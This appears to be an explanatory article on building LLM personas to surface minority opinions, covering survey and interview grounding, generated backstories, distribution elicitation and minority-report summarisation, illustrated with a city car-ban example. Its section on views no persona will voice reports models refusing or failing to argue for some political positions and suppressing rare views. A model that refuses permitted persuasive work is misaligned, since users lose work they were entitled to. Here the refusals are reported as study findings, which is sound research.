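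The ceiling is approximate. Hu and Collier call their regression a "weak baseline" because it ignores effects that appear only when attributes are combined. Most of their data also concern judgments of social media posts, and political choices can be far more predictable. In the 2012 American presidential election, attributes that included attitudes and behaviour explained 72% of the variation in people's votes. The ceiling also limits how well a persona can match particular people, which is not quite the same as limiting whether a view appears at all. A model that drew each answer at random from the opinions within a group would eventually produce the dissenting ones. In practice, models tend to overrepresent the group's most common opinion.

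Hu and Collier then tested how close models came to the ceiling, using 21 questions from the same election survey and two sets of attributes for each. Persona answers matched people's real answers more closely when the attributes were better predictors of those answers. One of the best models, Tulu 2 with 70 billion parameters, captured about 81% of what the regression explained. But where the regression explained less than 10%, the persona answers often had almost no relation to the real ones.

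In a separate test on toxicity ratings, personas helped most where people disagreed often but only slightly. A persona might move the model's rating from 3 to 4, but seldom from 0 to 4. This is discouraging for surfacing minority opinions, since many of them are far from a model's default answer.

Later work with much stronger models suggests that the problem is mainly in the attributes. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how 1,052 American adults had answered questions from the General Social Survey. In the revised results, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 60.4% of the time when given demographic attributes. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time. They also trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the same questions. It still reached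 only 62.2% with demographics alone, but 75.2% with richer information about each person.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) suggests that results like these are mixed because a group's average is a much easier target than the judgments of its members. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that removing demographics and personality traits from personas had no consistent effect on how closely the models matched people.

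*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* contradicts earlier findings that personas work best where people agree. It tested six models on four American and German surveys, using the ten questions with the most varied answers and the ten with the least varied from each survey. Personas matched the overall distribution of answers better than a model without personas on the varied questions, but worse on the others. Some of this advantage may be automatic, since any scattered set of answers will resemble an even split. However, the choice of attributes also mattered most on the varied questions, which scatter alone would not explain. The personas could include attitudes as well as demographics, so the result doesn't show that purely demographic personas work on contested questions.

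### Values, survey answers and interviews

Including values in a persona is an easy way around the limit of demographic descriptions. Two plumbers of the same age can disagree about the car-free centre because one puts clean air first and the other puts the freedom to drive first, and a persona can specify that priority. But as with any set written by hand, the researcher has to know in advance what divides people. Only someone who had already thought of charging drivers is likely to write a persona that puts "paying your own way" first.

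Past survey answers avoid this problem because real people supply the combinations, but there are hundreds of answers to choose from. In the American and German surveys, the simplest method worked best: put the five answers that correlate most strongly with answers to the target question in the persona. Asking a model to choose the five worked less well, and when the researchers asked models to score every attribute for importance, the rankings changed considerably between runs. Calculating correlations requires human answers to the question or a similar one, but a small sample may be enough.

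Including more of a person's survey answers in a persona helps up to a point. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built personas of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey with more than 900 answers per person in 2023. They ranked the questions by how much people's answers varied and added them in stages. The first three-quarters of the questions gave most of the benefit. However, they also cite a study in which a full survey history predicted people's answers no better than 14 demographic facts.

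Park and colleagues compared materials most directly, because they collected several kinds from the same participants. An AI interviewer spoke to each participant for about two hours, following a script that began with their life story and asking its own follow-up questions. The participants also filled in surveys and wrote a short paragraph about themselves. For every prediction, the researchers removed the target question from the survey answers, and they dropped target questions that closely resembled anything in the interview.

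| What the model received | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| A paragraph by the participant | 59.7% |
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| For comparison: the participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The paragraph did no better than demographics, even though participants wrote it themselves. So using a person's own words isn't enough if they don't cover the right things. Interviews worked better for questions about people's background, work and religion, while survey answers worked better for questions about attitudes. An interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the rest, the model had little relevant information. A general life interview may therefore not help much with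 a local dispute about cars unless the interviewer asks about transport.

For minority opinions, the spread of answers matters as much as accuracy. Answers from demographic personas had 70% of the human standard deviation, and the combined material raised this to 87%. The demographic personas' attitudes were also too strongly correlated with their place on the political spectrum, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the participants and 0.38 with the combined material. A liberal who dislikes one liberal policy is a typical holder of a minority opinion, and demographic personas tend to leave such people out.

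Participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 altogether. Shorter, cheaper interviews might work nearly as well, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. All the interviews were in English with American adults. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that sells simulations of people, but they designed the study and collected the data before that.

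### Life stories written by models

Generated life stories are an attempt to provide the detail of an interview without conducting one. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had base models complete the request "Tell me about yourself" about 10,000 times. They avoided post-trained chat models because those gave short, evasive and uniformly pleasant replies. They then asked each story's narrator demographic questions several times to estimate the probability that the narrator was, for example, over 65 or a university graduate. Finally, they matched stories to real survey respondents, scoring each match by multiplying the probabilities that the narrator had each of the respondent's attributes.

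The researchers compared these stories with two demographic prompts, a short biography and a list of questions and answers. The table shows each method's distance from human answers (lower is better) on 6 to 8 questions from each of three Pew surveys. The life-story figures come from the matching method that allowed one story to represent several respondents.

| Model and survey topic | Biography | Questions and answers | Life stories |
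|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, food and medicine | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.227 |
| Llama 3, politics | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3, artificial intelligence | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral, food and medicine | 0.260 | 0.347 | 0.247 |
| Mixtral, politics | 0.359 | 0.429 | 0.392 |
| Mixtral, artificial intelligence | 0.237 | 0.395 | 0.320 |

With Llama 3, the stories reduced the distance by 3 to 10% compared with the better demographic prompt, but with Mixtral, the plain biography did better than the stories in two cases. The study's headline improvement of up to 18% appears to come from comparing stories matched to respondents with stories assigned at random. Two random halves of the human respondents differed by only 0.06 to 0.09, much less than even the best personas differed from the respondents. A follow-up, *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), produced longer stories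 in the form of an interview and had a model check them for consistency.

Stories also carry a risk that demographic lists don't. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, compared four kinds of persona with increasing amounts of model-written material. The first contained only attributes sampled from census data. For the second, a model added measurable facts such as income and occupation. For the third, it added subjective attributes such as political affiliation and leisure interests, and for the fourth it wrote a free-form description. Six open models produced about a million personas in total.

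The researchers had the personas vote in the 2024 American presidential election. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes, the result moved further from the real one as the model-written share grew, until the Democrats won every state. The 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar drift. On other topics, the more elaborate personas were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheap polluting one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The election drift is an error because it can be checked against real results, but the researchers had no human answers to the other questions, so those answers show only that the personas drifted.

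This and Yao's finding that life stories produced the most varied answers can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A model can write a thousand different people who nearly all lean the same way. Their answers will differ widely in wording and subject, but the report will still lack conservative dissenters.

The details that models invent for personas can be heavily skewed. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to imagine each person, including race and politics. About 99% of the people GPT-4o imagined were white, and only about one in a thousand was conservative. The entire experiment, with five models and repeated runs, cost about $450 in computing. At that price, people can generate more personas without having to check whether they add any new kinds of people.

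### PERSONA and the problem of circular standards

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), a widely available test set, combines several of these materials in 1,586 profiles built to test whether models can adapt to different users. The profiles started with individual records from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. Individual records are better than published totals, which give the share of people over 65 and the share with high incomes but not how often the two go together. GPT-4 then checked the profiles for contradictions and removed about 8.5% of them. The researchers drew personality scores from published statistics and took quirks and mannerisms from a list they had written. GPT-4 filled in the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle.

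The finished profiles have up to 33 attributes. One describes a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who votes Democrat, gardens and talks with her hands. Another describes a ten-year-old who is "too young to have political views" and hums while concentrating.

Next, the researchers selected 3,868 questions that people had asked chatbots and that GPT-4 classed as controversial. They randomly assigned 200 to each profile. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing the profile, then criticised its answer from the persona's point of view and rewrote it. The two versions form a feedback pair, with the rewrite marked as the one the persona prefers. The 1,586 profiles produce 317,200 pairs in total.

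GPT-4 wrote both answers, and the researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the second, so no person expressed any of these preferences. When they asked GPT-4 to play the persona and choose, it picked the second answer 96% of the time, which mainly shows that GPT-4 is consistent with itself. The researchers also told GPT-4 that every persona prefers short answers and would hate long ones, so the retired manager and the ten-year-old have the same preference, though neither profile mentions it. A model that scores well on this data has learned to match GPT-4's portrayal of these people. If GPT-4 can't portray a Filipino-American Democrat who opposes her party on immigration, her opinion will be missing from the data, and the scores won't show the gap.

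Castricato and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with people's. They recruited 80 people online, showed each of them one of 20 personas, and asked them to pick the answers that persona would prefer on 10 questions. Agreement with GPT-4 was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that GPT-4 reads a profile much as other readers do. But the participants didn't know the people described and were told not to use their own preferences. They and GPT-4 could therefore agree on a wrong answer because they share a stereotype of, for example, retired Filipino-American managers.

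The data are still useful for comparing how well models follow the same description, because the standard stays fixed. To find out whether the preferences are true, researchers would need to recruit people who fit the profiles and ask them what they prefer. Li and colleagues also give a reason for doubt. They used a method from *PERSONA* to add model-written attributes to their own personas, and those additions made the election results worse.

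### Wording and format

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine ways of presenting the same attributes, combining three formats with three kinds of label. The formats were addressing the model as the persona ("You are…"), asking it to think of such a person, and giving the attributes as interview answers. The labels were a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", and a form-like list.

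The differences were largest when the personas described themselves. Names and the interview format both reduced stereotyped language, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for nonwhite personas. Some models wrote most of their self-descriptions in a language other than English when an English prompt used a phrase like "a Hispanic woman". The interview format largely prevented this.

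On 100 survey questions, the effect was much smaller. For the best model, the interview format reduced the distance to human answers from 0.14 to 0.12, but only with explicit labels; names didn't help. Random answers would have had a distance of 0.25, and two of the five models did worse than that, so the choice of model mattered far more than the format.

The advantage of the interview format may also depend on the kind of model. Lutz and colleagues used post-trained models, but when Moon and colleagues tested base models, the list of questions and answers did worse than the short biography in five of six comparisons. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that a person's original survey questions and answers worked better than a written summary of them, but this may be because a summary loses information. The results hardly changed when Hu and Collier reordered and reworded their attributes. It seems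 sensible to try two formats on a few questions and then focus on the persona's content.

### Selecting personas for each goal

For Overton pluralism, it is best to start from reasons rather than from people. A researcher working on the car question could first collect arguments from sources outside the model, such as consultation responses and letters to the local paper, and add those in the model's own plain answers. The researcher could then write one persona for each distinct reason, with an occupation that has a stake in the matter and a value that the persona puts first. Some personas should hold views that are unexpected for their occupation, like a taxi driver who wants the centre closed to cars. The persona-writing prompt in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) explicitly asks for attributes that "defy the common expectations" for an occupation. The researcher can then add a few personas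 taken from real interviews or surveys, which may bring in reasons nobody had listed, and stop when several new personas in a row add no new position. As with the four-persona set for the city, the number of personas that hold a view does not measure its support.

For distributional pluralism, the researcher first chooses a population and then draws a random sample of real people from it. The personas' attributes should come from these people's survey records, because a model that fills in missing details may skew the whole sample in one direction. The researcher should ask a small number of residents the actual question, find which recorded attributes correlate with their answers, and run the kind of regression Hu and Collier used to measure how much of the variation those attributes explain. If they explain less than about 10%, personas built from them will probably add little, and the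 money would be better spent on asking more residents. If they explain more, each sampled person becomes one persona, and the car question would again need about 100 personas. Matching generated stories to the sample is riskier, because one story may be matched to several people, which would reduce the variety.

For steerable pluralism, the user has already chosen the perspective, and the persona should contain little beyond what defines that perspective. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* cites a study in which irrelevant details, such as a favourite colour, lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with right answers. If the perspective is a value, stating the value may be enough. If it is a group, one persona will tend to return the group's usual view, so the researcher should use records or interviews from several members.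 A random 20 of the city's residents with limited mobility would include about five who want access left as it is, but would have only a one-in-three chance of including anyone who wants drivers to pay. Finding that view would mean deliberately looking for those residents.

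## Getting an answer from each persona

A plumber persona can answer the car question in a few sentences, but a minority report also needs a rough estimate of how common each answer is. A researcher can get this estimate from a model in three ways.

One way to get a persona's answers is to request a single answer many times, each in a fresh conversation, and count the results. Another is to read the model's probabilities. If the options are labeled A to D, the model assigns a probability to each letter just before it writes one, and users can see these probabilities in open models and some commercial services. Santurkar and colleagues measured models' opinions this way. A third way is to ask the model what share of a group would choose each option, which it writes out in a form such as "A: 55%, B: 25%".

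Suppose the persona is simply an adult resident of the city. The last three columns are invented for illustration.

| Position | Real share | 20 separate answers | Probabilities | Stated shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the centre, with exemptions | 62% | 17 | 84% | 55% |
| Leave access as it is | 25% | 3 | 14% | 25% |
| Close the centre to every car | 10% | 0 | 2.2% | 13% |
| Keep it open but charge drivers | 3% | 0 | 0.2% | 7% |

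The probabilities here are the real shares after the squaring used earlier. If twenty separate answers are drawn from them, the charge on drivers has only about a 4% chance of appearing at all. Reading the probabilities directly shows it at 0.2%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. The stated share of 7% is too high, but the reader can at least learn from it that the view may exist.

With a large persona set, a researcher usually takes one answer from each persona instead of many from one. This helps only if the differences between the personas change the model's answers.

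### Which method comes closest to people

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) made an early comparison in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They gave five models 100 questions from American opinion surveys, 100 from international surveys, and 235 about how likely people were to read a particular book. The models had to reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of one country. The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real group. In the car example, it is 23% for the separate answers, 22% for the probabilities and 7% for the stated shares.

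Instead of making separate calls, the researchers had each model write a run of 30 answers in one reply.

| Model | Stated shares | 30 answers in one reply | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 22.6% | 32.5% | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 22.9% | 27.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.4% | 32.8% | 49.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.1% | 31.8% | 45.5% |

Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 36.3%, so the probabilities did worse than a guess that used no information about the group. Flattening GPT-4's probabilities with a higher temperature cut its error to 27.3%, which suggests that much of the problem was overconfidence in the top option. The gap between the other two methods is harder to interpret, because with only 30 answers even a perfect sampler would have had an average error of 11.5%.

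A test with a biased coin shows that missing knowledge isn't the only cause. Meister and colleagues told a model the coin's chance of landing heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities for heads and tails were far from those given in the prompt, but it could state the right distribution and write a fairly accurate run of 30 flips.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini to predict how 20 groups of Americans, defined by ideology, race and gender, would answer 84 policy questions. For each group, they either asked the model for the whole distribution of answers or had it answer 20 times in separate calls as a member of the group, with a justification each time. The requested distribution was closer to the real answers in 77% of the 1,680 combinations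 of question and group. The 20 separate answers were often identical. They were sometimes more accurate when nearly everyone in the real group agreed, but those questions have few minority opinions to find.

This comparison puts personas at a disadvantage, because a model that plays the same moderate white woman 20 times is likely to give similar answers each time. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used fuller personas based on real respondents to four American and German surveys. It compared eight ways of getting answers from ten open models, generating 32 million answers. In one method, the model stated how likely each respondent was to choose each option, and the researchers averaged these figures for each group. This method matched the real groups best in three surveys and came close to the best in the fourth. Asking for one answer from a fixed list usually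 worked better for predicting a particular respondent's choice. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering did not consistently help with either task.

### When stated shares are too even

Stated distributions often spread opinion too widely, the opposite fault from repeated answers. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built personas from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. In four scenarios, each persona in a group of 40 chose one option, and the most popular option received 69% of choices on average. When Özkan asked directly for the population's distribution, the most popular option received only 36%. Özkan calls the 36% figure realistic but had no human answers to these scenarios, so the test shows only that the two methods disagree.

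Asking for the distribution of answers reduced the error on survey questions with real human answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three model families. But the standard deviation rose from 40–56% of the human figure to 126–137%. A mathematical correction that left the average answer unchanged lowered it to 111% and further reduced the error. Raising the temperature did not improve the persona answers. Özkan explains that temperature adds variation within each persona's answers, while the missing variation is between personas.

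*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found the same pattern with six models and the three datasets Meister and colleagues used. On a scale where 0 means everyone chooses the same option and 1 means an even split, people's answers scored 0.75, the models' probabilities 0.32 and their stated shares 0.85.

An overly even distribution can be mistaken for knowledge of a population. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match, among 66 countries and regions, to the stated shares of OLMo 3.1, an open model trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians happened to be almost evenly divided on these questions, so nearly even shares matched their answers closely.

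For the same reason, a rare option may receive a few per cent even if nobody supports it. The 7% for charging drivers could mean that the model has learned about people who want this, or only that it tends not to give any option 0%. A researcher could check by adding an option that almost nobody would choose, such as closing the city centre to pedestrians. If that option receives 5%, the 7% is poor evidence of a minority opinion.

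When Liu and colleagues had three models predict how particular groups would answer World Values Survey questions, the stated shares and the probabilities also differed on the most popular option 37% of the time. Neither method was consistently better at identifying that option, so the advantage of stated shares seems to come mainly from how they spread answers across the options.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two:

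D = w · P + (1 − w) · S

P is the distribution from the probabilities, S is the stated one, and w is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that D usually keeps the top option of P. On average, the mixture raised agreement with the model's top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the error against human answers from 28.8% to 33.8%. Its spread, 0.73, was almost the same as that of human answers, so a distribution can have the right spread and still put probability on the wrong options. The mixture is useful for describing what a model will actually say, but less useful for a minority report, because readers can already get the model's usual answer.

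Stated shares may also be accurate partly because the model is recalling published results. Özkan had a model predict a past national election, and its stated distribution was within 5.1% of the official result. The persona answers gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, when it had won 42.6%. But the election took place before the model's training data ended, and Özkan concludes that the model was recalling the result. A model asked about a local dispute over cars probably has no published result to recall.

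### Keeping the reasons

A model can answer as the plumber, or it can act more like a pollster and predict what share of self-employed plumbers would choose each option. The two approaches can overlap. Ahnert and colleagues told their models to act as "a political scientist predicting responses", even when each persona gave only one answer.

A percentage doesn't explain why people hold a view. If 7% of residents would charge drivers, you can't tell from that figure whether they want money for trams or think a ban is unfair to people who need a van. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up the follow-up questions and explanations that individual answers allow. Fixed options also exclude any position the researcher didn't think of.

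Verbalized sampling is a compromise that still produces written answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) have a model write five responses at once and attach a probability to each. One version of the prompt asks for responses from the "tails of the distribution", each with a probability below 0.10. The plumber persona could give five answers to the car question, each with its reasons, and the instruction would push the model away from the most obvious answer.

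This happens because different requests have different typical answers. A request for one joke about coffee typically gets the most familiar joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities typically gets a varied set. The researchers also measured how strongly annotators prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, the weight of this preference, α in the earlier formula, was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure familiarity.

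Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, it also brought donations closer to the amounts people actually gave. The researchers did not test it on contested opinions. When they asked a model to name American states, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten runs, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. For opinions, the stated probabilities might likewise reflect how much people write about a view, which can be very different from how many people hold it.

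It is also unclear how much the probabilities help. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found more variety with them than with a plain list of five, and human readers agreed, although the difference for jokes was small. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* tested simple questions with many right answers and found little benefit overall. When GPT-4o was allowed up to 100 answers, its plain list covered 93% of the right ones and its list with probabilities covered 87%.

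Collecting the percentages and the reasons separately makes sense for a minority report. Özkan proposes requesting the distribution first, then assigning each persona an answer that fits both its profile and the overall shares. With the stated shares in the car example, 7 of 100 personas would support charging drivers, probably including the plumber who would "sooner pay". The researcher could then ask those seven to explain why. Their explanations would show how a person could defend the view, though real supporters might have other reasons.

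### Views that no persona will voice

Some positions may be missing because the model refuses to argue for them or can't do so convincingly. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, looked for these limits in 27 models. Each model wrote short essays under eight extreme personas, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. The essays responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how far each essay agreed with its statement. Its ratings matched the researchers' own judgments 90% of the time on a sample of 248 essays.

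The researchers call the positions a model reached its Overton window, meaning the range of views it will express. The windows covered from 0.3% of the political space for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only eight models covered more than half. Most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for views that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism, but they could usually argue for strongly left-wing and liberal ones.

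The study can't distinguish unwillingness from inability, and its personas were only ideological labels. The windows may also make models look more restricted than they are, because each persona's position summarises its answers to all 62 statements. A model could argue for several authoritarian policies and still be placed near the centre. Newer models from OpenAI and Meta generally had wider windows than their predecessors, and GPT-5 mini's covered 62.5%.

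Later tests suggest that models' answers depend heavily on the instructions. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) reports that models gave neutral answers 38% of the time by default, but less than 1% of the time under extreme authoritarian or libertarian instructions. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted such steering much more in English than in the other languages tested, so a view that is missing in one language may appear in another.

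*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 220 contested questions. When asked for the strongest argument for a given side, all six argued for it at nearly full strength, regardless of which side they chose when forced to pick. When a user leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking the question through, the models followed the user's position less closely. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

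It may therefore help to ask the model for the strongest case a persona would make, instead of asking it to discuss what the persona might think. But Pradhan and colleagues gave each question only two sides and did not use extreme ideologies. Their results show that recent models can argue both sides of ordinary disputes, but not whether the gaps Azzopardi and Moshfeghi found have closed.

### Checking the answers

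Changing the order of the options is an easy way to check whether it affects the answers. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order and also switched between full wording and letters. They measured agreement across these versions on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For their largest models, agreement was 0.74 when the model chose one answer from a fixed list, 0.60 when it stated a distribution, and 0.27 when they read the probabilities of the first word. The smallest models scored 0.34 or less with every method. On the car question, the researcher should put the charge on drivers first in some runs and last in others, then average the results. If the charge gets 7% when it comes first but 1% when it comes last, the 7% mostly reflects its position on the list.

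Rewording can matter just as much, since "charge drivers" and "let drivers in if they pay" describe the same policy but may bring different people to mind. The test should also include an irrelevant change to the prompt. In Özkan's results, a relevant change moved the model's average answer by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant one moved it by 1.49. Without that comparison, the 1.13-point shift would have looked like evidence that the model was responding to the meaning of the change.

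Repeating the whole run shows how stable the answers are, and a view that appears in only one run of five should have a note saying so. Stable answers can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

The researcher should record refusals in their own column, along with evasive answers and replies that match none of the options. Suppose 100 personas receive a question, 8 refuse, and 2 of the remaining 92 express a rare view. Without the refusals, that view's share is 2.2%. But if all 8 personas that refused would have expressed it, the share would be 10%. The researcher should report a range of 2% to 10% and list which personas refused. If most of them were written to hold the rare view, the model has probably suppressed it, and the researcher will need to look for it in human writing or interviews.

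## Combining the answers into a minority report

Suppose a researcher has asked 40 personas, chosen for variety, the car question and now has to turn their answers into a page that a city councillor can read. It is safer to decide what the report will contain before a model writes any of it, because pasting all the answers into a chatbot and asking for a summary can easily lose the rarest view.

### From 40 answers to four views

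The researcher first breaks each answer into separate opinions, as Yao did, and labels each one as a position, a reason or a condition. The plumber persona might answer: "I can't carry a boiler on a tram. But the air by the ring road is bad for kids, so something has to change. Charge me to drive in, as long as it's once a day." This answer contains one position (charge drivers), two reasons (he needs a van, and the air is bad) and one condition (at most one charge a day).

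The labels matter because many extracted opinions aren't positions. On Yao's question about assertive women, one extracted opinion was "Assertiveness is often (mis)interpreted as aggression or a challenge to one's authority." People who disagree about what to do could all accept this explanation.

Next, the researcher groups the answers by position. Two answers belong together if each persona could accept the other's position as its own. Grouping by subject would misplace the plumber, who talks about vans, like the people who want no change, and about bad air, like the people who want a ban.

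A group can be any size, but the researcher rereads every group of one or two to check that it isn't an extraction error, and asks those personas the question again. The researcher then collects the reasons behind each position from the full answers, keeping different reasons separate. Finally, a model writes a short paragraph for each position, using only that group's material.

| Personas | Text in the report |
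|---|---|
| 23 | Majority view: close the centre to cars, with exemptions. Supporters want cleaner air and safer streets, and think exemptions would protect people who can't walk far. |
| 9 | Minority view: leave access as it is. Shopkeepers fear losing customers who drive, and some shift workers have no bus home. |
| 5 | Minority view: close the centre to every car. Supporters expect exemptions to multiply until the ban means little. |
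| 2 | Minority view: keep the centre open but charge drivers. One supporter needs a van and would rather pay than face a ban. The other wants the money for evening trams. |

The remaining persona took no position, and the report should mention this in a note. Keeping the last two reasons separate helps the councillor, because a charge that went into the general budget might satisfy the plumber but not the person who wants more trams.

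### Where an ordinary summary loses the smallest view

A chatbot given the same 40 answers might write: "Most respondents support closing the centre with exemptions, mainly for cleaner air. Others worry about trade and about people who need vans, while a few would ban all cars." This summary omits the plumber's proposal and mentions his van only as an objection to closure, even though it sounds fair. The model dropped the proposal when choosing what to include, and it made that choice while writing, so the researcher can't inspect the choice separately.

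*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested moving this choice to an earlier step. The researchers used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect of roughly 40% of films. One model extracted each critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing, a formula combined the verdicts, and another model wrote up the result. Some strong models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well when they combined the reviews while writing, but others did much worse. Combining the verdicts first gave good results more consistently.

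A minority report can use this order of work, but not the formula, which selects the overall description that disagrees least with the critics as a group. If the formula adds up the disagreements, the best description of each aspect is whatever most critics said. Applied to the 40 personas, it would return only closure with exemptions.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten questions about technology and public policy, and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions, and the order of the opinions also affected the results. Asking another chatbot to check a summary may not help much, because the correlation between chatbot and human ratings never exceeded 0.4. Giving every group a number and checking that each number has a paragraph is more reliable.

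Rules for fair selection don't necessarily protect very small groups either. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses one such rule, justified representation. When k opinions are chosen to represent n people, any group of at least n/k people who support the same opinion must include someone who supports a chosen opinion. With 40 personas and four places, the group needs at least 10 members. The two who want drivers to pay would qualify only if the list had at least 20 places. A stricter version stops a couple of popular opinions from satisfying the rule for everyone, but it still protects only groups of at least n/k people. A report meant to include rare views therefore needs a simpler rule that gives every position a place unless the researcher gives a reason for leaving it out.

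### How existing systems merge voices

Published systems represent different viewpoints in quite different ways. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) gives a chatbot comments from small models trained on the writing of different communities. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) instead uses invented personas, in a system called EthosAgents. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) is a programming library for simulated discussions. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI devil's advocate to conversations between people.

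| Design | Voices | How it merges them | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Six models trained on left, centre and right-leaning news and social media | A chatbot comments on the question with the six comments as source material | Share of relevant values that the answer reflects |
| Zhong and colleagues | Six personas that a model invents for each question | A chatbot summarises their comments | The same measure, on 1,649 health situations |
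| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Personas based on real respondents to a US election survey | Personas answer separately or see one another's answers, and a moderator can summarise | Whether a target audience prefers the result |
| Lee and colleagues | AI counterarguments, sometimes mixed with a member's private messages | It posts them in the group chat | Ratings by 96 people in 24 groups |

Modular Pluralism increased coverage of values by an average of 68.5%, but from a low starting point. With the six standard models, ChatGPT's answers reflected 29% of the values listed for each situation. Adding models trained on texts about world cultures raised this to 38%. Much of the loss seems to occur when the community comments are merged into one answer. An automatic check found that only 51.2% of the comments supported any sentence in the final answer, and that 33.8% of the sentences had no basis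 in any comment. The check may have missed loose paraphrases, and the added sentences may have been sensible, but in a minority report they would look like views that some persona had expressed.

EthosAgents covered more values than the plain chatbot on five of seven models. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5-7B, from 32.4% to 44.3%, but coverage fell from 38.6% to 30.2% on Gemma-7B and from 26.7% to 21.1% on ChatGPT. The paper gives two figures for EthosAgents on Qwen2.5-14B, 42.7% and 25.5%, and if the lower one is right, the plain chatbot covered more values there too.

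It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from having several perspectives. On Qwen2.5-7B, a single persona already raised coverage to 38.0%, three reached 43.7%, and six added little more. Each persona had instructions to include two or three moral values and the relevant rights or duties, which the test counts. Some personas also overlapped. When asked whether to refuse to share junk food with a very obese person, at least three argued mainly from health.

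In the Plurals experiments, conservatives compared ideas for selling solar panels and preferred those from a simulated conservative focus group over a chatbot's direct suggestions in 88% of trials. Liberals preferred the simulated groups' proposals for charter schools in 69% of trials and for homeless shelters in 66%. These results show that a set of personas can help tailor a message to an audience, but they provide little evidence about minority opinions because each group contained only one political side. The moderator's instructions determine which answers it keeps. In one example from the paper, the moderator is instructed to select the most novel ideas, but a researcher could instead tell it to keep every distinct position.

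Of the four experiments, only the devil's advocate experiment tested what happens when an AI presents dissenting views to a group. Each group had three "senior" members and one "junior" member. The junior's instructions favoured a riskier choice, and the junior believed that the seniors would decide the junior's pay. In one version, the AI questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other, based on a design from Lee and Kim's *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), the junior could also send the AI private messages, which the AI reworded and posted as its own.

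| Average rating by juniors (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
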